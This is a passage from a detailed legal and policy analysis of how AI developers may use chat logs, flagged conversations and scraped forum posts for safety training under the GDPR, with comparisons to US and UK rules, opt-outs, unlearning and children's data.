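| Ordinary chats | Used unless the user opts out | Used where the user "has opted into" training | Used if the user chooses to allow it |
| Rated or reported chats | Used even after an opt-out | Used if submitted as feedback | Used if the user explicitly provides them |
| Flagged chats | Used even after an opt-out, if flagged for safety review | Used if flagged for violating the usage policy | Used if flagged for safety review |
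| Purpose of using flagged chats | Detecting harmful content, enforcing policies, advancing safety research | Training in general | Detection and enforcement, including models for the Safeguards team |

The two descriptions of ordinary chats are hard to reconcile, because someone who never used the toggle has neither opted out nor opted in. The privacy policy is probably the better guide for people with accounts, because Anthropic refers registered users to it at the start of the training notice.

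The wording on flagged chats matters more. The privacy policy would allow Anthropic to use a conversation flagged for review even if the flag was a mistake. The training notice's phrase, "flagged for violating our Usage Policy", is narrower if it means that a violation took place. The purposes also differ. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* mentions models for the Safeguards team, while "AI safety research" in the privacy policy could cover almost any alignment project.

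According to the policy text that ConductAtlas captured, Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID and trains internal "classification and generative models" on it. Unlike a classifier, a generative model might repeat content it was trained on. Keeping the model internal reduces that risk but does not remove it.

These exceptions predate the opt-out. The opt-in version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed training on flagged and reported conversations. The exceptions remain in the version dated 10 September 2026, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. OpenAI makes a similar exception for feedback, but its European policy lists none for flagged conversations.

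Suppose a user has turned off training, so Anthropic normally keeps her chats for 30 days. If she presses thumbs-down because an answer about her medication was wrong, Anthropic may then keep the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it. She may well want the company to fix the error, but an option to send the rating without the conversation would let her choose whether to share both.

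The feedback exception is the easier of the two to defend, because the user does something to trigger it. If a notice beside the button explains what the company will keep and why, pressing the button could amount to consent. A flagged user has done nothing to agree, so the company has to rely on legitimate interest, which gives the user a right to object under Article 21. The company can't add its own exceptions to that right, as it can with an opt-out it created.

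### Whether safety can override an objection

To refuse an objection, a company must show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests. This is a stricter requirement than the balancing test, in which the company weighs its interest against those of everyone in the dataset. The company now has to justify continuing to use the data of one person who has explained why this harms them. In its 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interest, the EDPB wrote that the grounds should be essential to the controller and gave the example of protecting its systems from serious immediate harm, so a benefit to the company would not necessarily be enough.

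Safety has a stronger claim than most business interests to be a compelling ground for refusing an objection under Article 21 of the GDPR. People who make harmful requests have good reason to object, and if a lab had to accept every objection, someone who found a new way to get poison recipes out of a chatbot could stop the lab from training its model against that method. Article 21 lets a company rely on grounds beyond its own profit, so the lab can cite the interests of potential victims.

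However, the lab has to show that it needs the particular conversation someone has objected to. Suppose 1% of the people behind the hypothetical lab's 5,000 flagged conversations object, and the lab removes 50 conversations as a result. If the classifier's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.3), where *n* is the number of examples and the exponent is invented but plausible, losing 50 examples multiplies the error rate by (4,950 / 5,000)^(−0.3), or about 1.003. An error rate of 5% would become 5.015%, an increase too small to be a compelling reason for keeping the conversations.

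Some conversations are worth far more to the lab than others, and the poisoner's new trick may appear only once in the whole log. But the lab needs only the trick, and a member of staff can write ten fresh examples of it without keeping the man's account of his marriage or the name of the relative he wanted to poison. Once a less intrusive substitute works, the original conversation is no longer essential.

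The answer also depends on what the lab does with the data. It has a strong case for keeping a record of the poisoner's conversation to enforce a ban on his account or assist an investigation. Its case for training a classifier on his exact words is weak unless it can show that rewritten examples perform worse. It has hardly any case for using the conversation in general safety research, because it can't say what would go wrong without his data.

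If a user who described suicidal thoughts later objects to training on her words, her objection should nearly always succeed. Her reasons are obvious, she has threatened nobody, and a lab that refused would be overriding the wishes of a person in crisis in order to protect others like her. The lab may still need similar examples, but it can ask volunteers or clinicians to help write them.

A sensible lab would therefore accept objections to training by default, and require a written decision from someone senior for each refusal. While the lab considers an objection, the person who made it can ask the lab under Article 18 to restrict their data, which means storing the data without using them. It is simpler to set the conversation aside as soon as the objection arrives.

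### One conversation from the log to the finished model

Whether a lab can carry out these requests depends on when they arrive. Suppose the hypothetical lab trains on ratings by default, as OpenAI does, instead of asking for consent. On 2 March a user asks whether new tablets could be making her mother dizzy, and gives the answer a thumbs-up. The lab stores the conversation under her account number in a log with 12 million others.

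On 20 March the lab copies 46,000 rated health conversations into a working set. The lab gives each conversation a random code, and a separate server holds the table that links codes to accounts. Filters and human checkers remove 6,000 items. On 1 April the lab freezes the remaining 40,000 as its training set. It trains the reward model from 10 to 12 April, uses that model to train the assistant from 20 April to 10 May, and releases the assistant on 1 June.

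| She opts out on | Where her conversation has gone | What the lab can do | What remains in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The log | Mark her account so that the selection skips it | Nothing |
| 25 March | The working set | Find her code and delete the copy | Nothing |
| 5 April | The frozen training set | Issue a new version with 39,999 items | Nothing |
| 15 April | The reward model | Delete the item and retrain the reward model in two days | Nothing, if the lab retrains |
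| 20 May | The assistant, before release | Delete the item and repeat about three weeks of training, or leave the item out next time | A slight influence, unless the lab retrains |
| 1 August | The released assistant | Leave the item out of the next version | A slight influence until the lab replaces the assistant |

Removal is easy until 10 April and still quite easy until 20 April, because no assistant has yet learned from the reward model. A lab could check for new opt-outs on 19 April and retrain the reward model if there are any. Many pipelines will train several assistants from one reward model, so a late removal requires more retraining.

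In this pipeline, the reward model learns from the text of her conversation and the thumbs-up, and the assistant learns from the reward model's scores, not from the text itself. The assistant is therefore unlikely to repeat her words. If the lab also uses the conversation as a worked example, the assistant learns to reproduce the text directly and is more likely to repeat it. The lab has to record every use of each item, or it won't know which models an opt-out affects.

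From 20 March, removal also depends on the lab keeping the table that links codes to accounts. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training and separates chats from user IDs before using them. To do both, a company needs to keep some link, such as a random conversation number, between the chat in a user's history and any copy it plans to train on.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's policy lets the company re-identify flagged content to enforce its terms against the user responsible. A company that can trace a flagged conversation to its author to close an account can also find that conversation to act on the author's objection, so it can't easily claim that flagged conversations are untraceable.

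Deleted items usually come back through copies. The lab may have sent the working set to a contractor, stored it in a backup or produced shortened versions of some conversations. It should keep a suppression list of codes to exclude from all future imports, and apply it whenever it restores a backup or draws a new sample from the log. The list is personal data as long as the codes can be traced to accounts, so it should contain only the codes.

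Legal deadlines are long compared with this schedule. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. An objection made on 5 April could in theory be answered as late as 5 July, five weeks after the release. But the lab must act without undue delay, and it would struggle to justify taking three months to remove one item from a list.

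### When the data are already in the model

If a software fault causes the lab to miss 300 objections and the lab finds out only after releasing the model, the training on those conversations was probably unlawful. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, how this affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it.

If a lab unlawfully trained a model that contains personal data and also runs it, authorities have to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the model's use. They would ask whether training and operating the model serve separate purposes. If the lab relies on legitimate interest to operate the model, the unlawful training also counts in the balancing test for that use.

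Another company that runs the model must appropriately check how the lab developed it, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. A hospital that licenses the health assistant would not have to inspect all 40,000 ratings, but it couldn't ignore a published decision against the lab.

If the lab can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation itself, and the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. To meet this demanding standard, the lab must show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. An authority can still punish the lab for the training and order corrective measures.

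This gives labs a good reason to prevent memorisation, but little comfort to the 300 people. The lab may keep the improvement it gained from their conversations as long as the model can't reveal anything about them. That is consistent with the purpose of data protection law, which protects people in relation to their data but gives them no share in what others learn from them. The outcome won't satisfy someone who objected because she didn't want to help build the product at all.

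Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular training data from a model. The only certain method is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the data and retrain without them. This is far more practical for alignment data than for web text. The 300 conversations were not used in pre-training, so the lab can keep the pre-trained model and repeat only post-training.

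A lab can also plan for removals by splitting its ratings among several reward models. Instead of training one model on 40,000 ratings, it could train ten on 4,000 each and average their scores. To remove a conversation, it would then retrain only the model trained on it, using about a tenth of the compute. The average may be somewhat less accurate because each model learns from less data, and an assistant already trained on the old scores would still need retraining.

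Approximate methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to make the unwanted text less probable. They are much faster and can stop a model from readily reproducing a passage. But researchers have found that supposedly forgotten text can return after further fine-tuning, or after a developer compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. A test in which the model doesn't repeat the passage shows only that those prompts failed to retrieve it. A lab can use these methods to reduce the risk while it prepares the next version, but it should not tell people that their data are gone.

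The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) advised Facebook and Instagram users to object before Meta began training, because training "cannot simply be reversed". Anthropic warns that requests about its training data are complex to carry out and that people's rights are limited. OpenAI takes its models' "technical capabilities" into account when it considers requests to correct or remove inaccurate output. Neither company promises in these documents to remove a person's data from a finished model.

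### Opt-out lists for scraped text

People whose posts a developer scrapes have no account with the developer, so they can't opt out through account settings. The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests that developers keep an opt-out list. People would tell the developer how they are identified on particular websites, before collection if possible, and the developer would exclude their material.

For the open forum in the health example, a member would enter her username and perhaps a link to one of her posts. The lab had planned to drop usernames immediately, but it would have to keep them, separately from the text, until the two-month opt-out period ends. It could store each username as a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same name. It would then compare the codes on its opt-out list with those attached to the posts, delete the matching posts, and discard the codes. Usernames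 are easy to guess, so the lab should add a secret key to the scrambling.

The opt-out list works for a member who hears about it and remembers her username, but many people will do neither. A member has to know that the lab exists and that it intends to collect from this forum. She may have closed her account years ago and lost access to the email address that would prove it was hers. Anthropic, for example, may ask for enough information to confirm a person's identity before acting on a request. This is a reasonable precaution against impostors, but it means that someone who wrote under a pseudonym has to give the company her real name or some other proof to be left out.

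Relatives described in posts have a harder time opting out than the posters do. A husband whose wife wrote about his depression has no username to enter, and his first name would match thousands of other people. Quotations are also a problem because a reply may contain the entire text of a post whose author opted out. The lab can search for copied passages, but it will miss paraphrases.

Each developer keeps its own opt-out list. If twenty companies scrape a forum, a member has to find twenty forms, and developers that downloaded an old copy secondhand may never learn that she objected. A setting on the forum itself would be far better, because she could tick one box and the forum would mark her posts in a format that every crawler could read. She would need no identity check, since she is already logged in. Robots.txt doesn't offer this because it records the site operator's choice.

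A list is still worth having, particularly for people who already know that their posts are online and could harm them. But if only 40 of 30,000 posters use it, the lab can't argue that the other 29,960 approved.

### Whether people know and use the settings

Companies' own users have a better chance of finding an opt-out setting, but most surveys suggest that many don't know they need one. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Most did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. The survey took place in June and July 2024, before some of the publicity about Meta and Anthropic.

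Awareness was still low in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults found that 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Once they learned of it, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo markets a rival service as private, and its sample included people who don't use chatbots.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant saw four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations, compared with 46% for the button that deletes a conversation. About 157 people saw each control, so the 14% is roughly 22 people, and the true rate among similar users could plausibly be from 9% to 19%.

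Participants found deletion much easier to understand than the training opt-out. One was unsure whether her messages would train only her own chatbot or everyone's. The opt-out scored lowest of the nine controls for making people feel protected, partly because it made them aware of a use they had not considered. These scores were relative to deletion, so they do not show that an opt-out makes people feel less safe than having no control at all.

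A small experiment suggests that few people use opt-outs at least partly because they don't see them, though some may also not mind their data being used. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students office tasks on a simulated version of ChatGPT. In the first session, none of them looked for the privacy settings. In the second, a panel showed them the training opt-out whenever they were about to send personal details, and four turned training off. Another student said she would opt out, but decided to keep sharing after reading the description, which was copied from ChatGPT.

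Ten students working with made-up documents are not enough to estimate what proportion of the public would opt out. The change from none to four is still striking because these students should find a settings menu easily. The student who changed her mind also shows how much depends on the company's wording. A description that mentions improving the model for everyone but omits how long the company keeps the chats will produce fewer refusals.

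Settings can also change after people have used them. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, a 2025 analysis of users' comments, includes a complaint that OpenAI had renamed its training setting, so published guides no longer matched it. Another user reported that a policy update had switched sharing back on. Such comments show what confuses people but not how often it happens, and the second may describe a fault or a mistake by the user. A lab can rule out such disputes by recording each choice with its date and checking after every update that no refusal has been changed to permission.

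These findings weaken opt-outs as a safeguard in the balancing test. The Cologne court considered Meta's opt-out effective after Meta had notified users in its apps and by email, which is much more notice than a line in a settings menu gives. A lab that relies on an opt-out should find out whether its users know about it. It could ask a random 5,000 of them a plain question about training, with no answer preselected, and compare their refusal rate with the opt-out rate among users who have only the setting. If 3% opt out through the menu and 35% refuse when asked, about a third of the users it trains on would probably have said no.

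## Sensitive data and children's data in safety training

To teach a model to respond well to a suicidal user, a developer needs examples of people talking about suicide. The same goes for abuse, extremism and illness, and real examples contain the personal data that EU law restricts most. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 10 allows a company to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where a law with appropriate safeguards authorises it.

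A legal basis under Article 6 does not lift either restriction. Even if the hypothetical lab has a strong legitimate interest in its 5,000 flagged conversations, it may have no right to train on most of them.

### How much counts as sensitive

The Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly, as the Cologne court summarised in its Meta judgment (published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW). Data are health data if someone could deduce a person's state of health from them, so a user who asks how long lithium takes to work has probably revealed something about her health without naming an illness. Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data protects the people a user mentions as well as the user, and it applies even if the company was not looking for such data. If a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest, one sensitive item brings the whole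 dataset under the prohibition.

Information can be health data even if it is false, and many flags on conversations are wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier scans 100,000 messages, catches 90% of the 50 that contain such signs, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It produces 45 correct flags and about 500 false ones. If the lab links the false flags to accounts, each is health data about a user who may never have had a suicidal thought.

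### The exceptions and their limits

Few of Article 9's ten exceptions are useful to a private lab, and the most useful is explicit consent. The user has to agree in an express statement that covers both the sensitive data and the training, so a general setting about improving the model is not enough. Consent covers only what the user reveals about herself, and a user in crisis is in no state to give it. A lab could ask some weeks later, but it should first ask a clinician whether the message might do harm. For data on offences, consent is not enough unless national law makes it sufficient.

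To train on the 80,000 forum exchanges, the lab needs the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Cologne court held that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information accessible to the general public. It accepted that people do this when they post about themselves on a public account, since the average user must know that anyone can read the post. On that reasoning, members of the open forum have made their own symptoms public. But nobody can waive this protection for someone else, so the lab has to make any relatives mentioned in a post unidentifiable or drop the exchange.

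The research exception applies only when it has a basis in EU or national law. Germany's federal data protection act, for example, allows research on sensitive data without consent if the interest in the research considerably outweighs the person's interests. A lab that studied how people describe suicidal thoughts and published the results might qualify in some countries, but it would have a much weaker case for using the same conversations to train its next product.

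The exception for substantial public interest also depends on a specific law, and the nearest one for AI concerns bias. According to DPA, a newsletter on digital policy, the Council adopted a regulation in June 2026 that takes an AI Act rule on detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems and extends it to other AI systems and models, where the use of sensitive data is strictly necessary. A lab might use this rule to check whether its classifier misses suicidal messages from one ethnic group, and to correct the fault, but could not use it to teach an assistant how to talk to suicidal people in general. The Digital Omnibus's wider exception for AI training is still a proposal, though White reports that the member states kept it with new safeguards.

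### The search engine ruling

A crawler will pick up some sensitive data that no exception covers. Search engines have the same problem, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed in *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019). Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a local politician's intimate relationship with a mayor, and others led to reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, France's data protection authority (the CNIL) declined to intervene, and the country's highest administrative court asked the CJEU whether the restrictions on sensitive and criminal data applied to search engines at all.

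The CJEU refused to exempt search engines from the restrictions in Articles 9 and 10, but held that these bind them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to check a link against those articles once the person concerned asks for its removal. A literal reading would have required Google to find an exception for every sensitive page before indexing it. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that nobody has ever established which exception Google had been using. That is a good reason for caution in extending the ruling, because the CJEU reached a workable result without fitting it to the exceptions listed in Article 9.

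In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB accepts that the ruling can be relevant to AI training, but not as a general exemption. A developer must show that its case meets four conditions:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
- Sensitive data get in only incidentally and residually, and the developer does not intend to process them.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the data include sensitive information, and therefore to keep it out.
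- The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to stop sensitive data from spreading.

The fourth condition includes at least the following measures.

| Stage | What the EDPB expects |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out sensitive data, and exclude sites that by their nature contain them or that mainly minors use |
| After collection | Delete sensitive data immediately or as soon as anyone identifies them, including when a person makes a plausible request |
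| During development | Prevent extraction from the model, test it against current privacy attacks, and add output filters |
| In use | Monitor outputs constantly, tighten filters or restrict prompts when sensitive data appear, and consider unlearning in the longer term |

The Cologne court was more lenient. It held that when training is not aimed at sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. It argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, and that legislators who wanted Europe to lead in AI cannot have intended this. The EDPB, by contrast, expects developers to filter and delete without waiting for a request. The difference matters most to people whom others have written about, because they seldom know there is data they could ask to have removed.

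### Why the ruling hardly helps a health dataset

The court and the EDPB both limit this reasoning to sensitive data that a developer did not set out to collect. The reasoning suits a broad crawl that picks up a few medical details among unrelated pages, because the developer couldn't have listed those details in advance and loses little by deleting them.

The hypothetical lab chose its 80,000 exchanges from a forum's symptoms section because they are about health, so it fails the second condition. It also fails the third, because it knows what the threads contain. It could not carry out the required measures either, because deleting all the health data would leave it without a dataset. The flagged conversations fit the ruling even less well, because a classifier has already sorted them by sensitive content and they come from the lab's own users, whose data the draft does not cover.

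The ruling might still help with sensitive data that a lab's filters miss. For example, someone asking about migraines may mention that her neighbour is a Jehovah's Witness. Because the lab was not looking for anyone's religion, it can argue that the remark is incidental. The lab would still have to delete the remark on finding it.

### Sorting the 5,000 flagged conversations

A lab can use a flagged conversation to detect abuse or help the user, to train a classifier, or to train the assistant. The law may allow one of these uses but not the others. Suppose reviewers sort the 5,000 conversations by content.

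| Content | Items | Detecting abuse or helping the user | Training a classifier | Training the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own suicidal thoughts, self-harm or overdose | 1,900 | Keep briefly | With explicit consent | With explicit consent, after removing identifying details |
| Abuse the user has suffered | 500 | Keep briefly | With explicit consent, leaving out the abuser and others | The same, though a newly written case is safer |
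| Threats or plans to hurt someone | 400 | Keep while a ban or investigation requires it | Only the method, rewritten without the people | No |
| Extremist views | 200 | Keep if they break the usage rules | Only the type of argument, rewritten | No |
| Harmful requests that reveal nothing sensitive | 500 | Keep | Yes, unless the user successfully objects | Possibly, using the request alone |
| False alarms, such as a scene from a novel | 1,500 | Correct the flag, then delete | Yes, if the text reveals nothing sensitive and has no link to the user | Only under the rules for ordinary chats |

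Reading a conversation to detect harm is also processing, so it needs an exception when the content is sensitive. No exception covers safety as such. One covers a person's vital interests if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which would apply to a user who has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness. Another covers legal claims, such as a dispute over a banned account. Neither clearly covers routine scanning of everyone's messages. A lab could ask for explicit consent to safety checks at sign-up, but an authority may doubt that the consent is free if people can't use the service without giving it. Some national laws may allow such scanning.

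The purpose at least limits how long the lab keeps the data. When a user report or a third party alerts Anthropic to a suicide risk, it has procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is. A lab needs the conversation for days or weeks to make such an assessment, but it may keep a training set for years.

Extremist views usually reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. If a user confesses to stealing morphine from a hospital, the conversation may fall under Article 10, which covers data on criminal offences. The CJEU held in *GC and Others* that information about criminal proceedings counts as such data. It is less clear whether an unproven confession to a chatbot counts, so a cautious lab would assume that it does.

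If 30% of the people in the top two rows consent, the lab gets 720 conversations about distress or abuse instead of 2,400. It can still use up to 2,000 harmless or impersonal ones, so the classifier will have plenty of examples of what not to flag but far fewer from the people it is meant to identify.

Even the 720 might be too many for some companies. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had committed not to use special category data for AI training. It did not say whether the commitments allow exceptions for users who consent or for safety work. The law itself can allow use with consent, since the DPC's position is that such data may not be used "unless in full compliance with the GDPR".

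### Children's data

A person's age is not special category data, but the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight in the balancing test. Regulators want children's data excluded from training where possible, as the EDPB's draft and the DPC's talks with LinkedIn show. Yet King and colleagues found that four of the six American developers they studied appeared to include children's chats in training.

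Consent does little to solve the problem. For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR lets children consent to the use of their data from age 16, which member states may lower to 13. Below that age, a parent has to consent. A 12-year-old who tells a chatbot that her father hits her cannot be expected to ask him for permission. The GDPR's preamble waives parental consent for counselling services aimed at children, but adding her words to a training set is not part of counselling her.

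Children use assistants even where the terms forbid it, so models must respond safely to them. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18 and asks them to confirm it. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, classifiers flag users who say they are younger, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, found in 2026 that Claude kept offering crisis resources when testers tried to change the subject, but that its age checks "aren't foolproof".

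A classifier that recognises 14-year-olds by their writing has to learn from examples of how 14-year-olds write. A lab can ask clinicians who treat adolescents to help write these examples, or it can run a study with older teenagers, subject to their parents' agreement and ethical review. It should keep a real child's flagged conversation only as long as it takes to respond, and never move it into a training set.

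An age filter on accounts also misses most of the children in a health dataset, because adults write about them, as when parents ask about their baby's rash or their teenager's self-harm. A parent can usually consent for a small child, though the lab should ask for that consent separately. A parent's consent is much less convincing for a 15-year-old who has hidden her scars from everyone else. A parent's public forum post also probably doesn't make a child's illness "manifestly" public, since the child did not decide to publish it. Cases about children are medically valuable because children's symptoms and doses differ from adults'. The lab should therefore keep the clinical facts, but change the age slightly and alter anything else that could identify the family.

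### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to distress

In October 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it trained its model to handle sensitive conversations. It first wrote guides to what these conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's answers or rating their safety. OpenAI then trained the model further and compared it with earlier versions.

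| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

If all of the 700 million ChatGPT users that King and colleagues cite for August 2025 were active in a given week, 0.15% of them would be about a million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

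The clinicians' judgments are better evidence than the automated scores, which measure how well the model follows the same guides that OpenAI used to train it. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI also chose difficult test cases, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Using real traffic, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guides had become 65 to 80% less frequent.

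OpenAI is much less specific about its data. It used "data from real-world conversations" to understand where risks arise, and clinicians wrote responses to "mental health-related prompts". It does not state whether those prompts came from users, whether the training data included any user's conversations about a crisis, or which Article 9 exception covered its European users, all of which a regulator would need to know.

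Some of OpenAI's safety measures don't require training on users' words. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. It has since added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that help the model recognise a risk that builds over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where a user might harm others.

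OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. That respects data minimisation, but a note that a user seemed suicidal consists almost entirely of health data. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An inaccurate note about a user's health is still health data, so the user ought to be able to see and correct it.

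### Whether the limits make models less safe

The argument for strict limits is that people write to chatbots about suicide or abuse when they are least able to protect their own interests, and many have told no one else. If a model repeated their words, or if they merely learned that a company had trained on what they wrote, they might not ask for help again. The EDPB recognises a similar chilling effect for scraped posts, but cites no measurements.

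Models are also probably more likely to memorise small sets of alignment data than web text, although none of the companies discussed here has published a measurement for its own distress data. The Cologne court relied on the view that details tend to get lost in a huge dataset if they appear only once and the developer does not train on them repeatedly. A set of a few thousand crisis conversations is small, and developers often train on such sets several times.

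Critics of limits on using sensitive data reply that the people those limits protect also suffer if models handle crises badly. Invented messages may be unrealistically clear, since someone in despair may joke, change the subject or mention a plan only in passing. A developer that trains only on conversations people agree to share may never see any from the most isolated users.

The published evidence does not show how much real conversations add to safety training. OpenAI reported large improvements alongside clinicians' work, but did not give separate figures for models trained with and without real conversations. Anthropic trains on people's preferences and on data it generates itself, and has tested its models on both invented and real material. Its late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single invented messages with a clear risk. When continuing real conversations that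 users had shared through the feedback button, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%.

The real conversations were harder because they came from older models, which had sometimes handled them less well, and the newer models had to change course midway. The result therefore does not prove that invented messages are too easy. Compared with their scores in a separate test of longer conversations, 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, one model did better on the real conversations and the other did worse. The length and direction of a conversation may matter more than whether a real person wrote it.

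Anthropic's test does show that real conversations are useful for testing, which requires far fewer of them than training. To estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a lab needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384 conversations. Testing on them is still processing and needs explicit consent, but the 720 that the hypothetical lab obtained would be more than enough. The lab could train on examples that clinicians wrote, test on the real conversations, and ask for more of them only if the assistant failed in ways the written examples had not covered.

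## Rules outside the EU and their effect on a global dataset

The hypothetical lab with the health dataset has so far had users only in the EU. If it offers its assistant worldwide, it will want to train on the new users' data too, and developers normally train one model for all users. The United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, South Korea and Canada have all legislated on training data or ruled on a company's use of it. They disagree even on whether privacy law applies to public forum posts.

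### The United States

A private company in the United States generally needs no legal basis to train on personal data, because the country has no general federal privacy law. When Brazil stopped Meta from training on users' posts in July 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that such training was already happening in the United States. The main limits come from state laws, especially California's, and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

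The California Consumer Privacy Act does not cover most public text. According to the summary of the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2023), personal information does not include "publicly available" information, such as whatever a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. According to the Legislature's *SB435*, a bill that proposed to narrow the definition, publicly available information also includes information that someone else has passed on, unless the person it concerns had restricted it to a specific audience.

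If a Californian describes her own migraine on an open forum, a lab can use her post without a balancing test or an opt-out list. It may also be able to use what she writes about her husband's depression, if he told her about it without asking her to keep it private. In the EU, her post would not count as him making his own health data public.

The Act does cover chats, which users have not made public. Californians can ask what a company holds about them, have it delete what it collected from them, and stop it from selling their data or sharing them for targeted advertising. None of these rights lets them refuse training by the company whose assistant they use. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, but an exception for maintaining or improving a service's quality and safety would probably cover much post-training. The right to know what a company holds has been hard to use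 for training data. In 2024 comments to California's privacy regulator, a group at UCLA Law complained that AI companies had answered its requests inadequately.

The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. Its order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from those data (Mintz, 2024). In January 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app, ninety days to delete models it had built on users' photos. The company confirmed the deletion a year later. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports allegations that Everalbum told users face recognition was off unless they activated it, although it was on by default, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

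In 2022, the FTC issued another order, against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) reports that the company had allegedly collected data without parental consent through a health app marketed to children as young as eight.

An order with the phrase "in whole or in part" would cover the whole reward model even if only 300 of the lab's 40,000 rated conversations (0.75%) came from users who had opted out. The EDPB, by contrast, expects an order to delete a model to be proportionate.

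The FTC can act against a lab only if the lab has broken a promise, engaged in an unfair practice or breached a specific law, such as the one on children's data. It therefore has little basis for acting against a lab that plainly tells American adults it trains on their chats. It can act against a lab that offers an opt-out and then ignores it, even though no law required the lab to offer one.

Future FTC orders may be milder. On 30 March 2026 the FTC settled with the owner of OkCupid, a dating site that had passed about three million users' photos to an AI company for face recognition. Ho (2026) reports in *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI* that the settlement involved no payment. On the same day Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) suggested in *US FTC could be headed away from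 data-deletion remedies* that the FTC might stop ordering such deletion.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so the grounds for training are nearly the same. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), regards legitimate interest as the only basis currently available for scraped text. The ICO's *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* is stricter about whether scraping is necessary than the ICO was at first. The ICO had assumed that most generative AI training needed scraping, but publishers told it in a consultation that they collect data directly from people and license that data. It now expects developers to show why they could not use such sources instead. It also warns against assuming that a model is beneficial because it is innovative.

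The ICO is more lenient than the EU about inferences. In the EU, even a user's question about lithium probably counts as health data. The ICO makes an exception when someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the company does not intend to. That exception would help a lab that trains on general chats, but not one that selects chats because they discuss symptoms.

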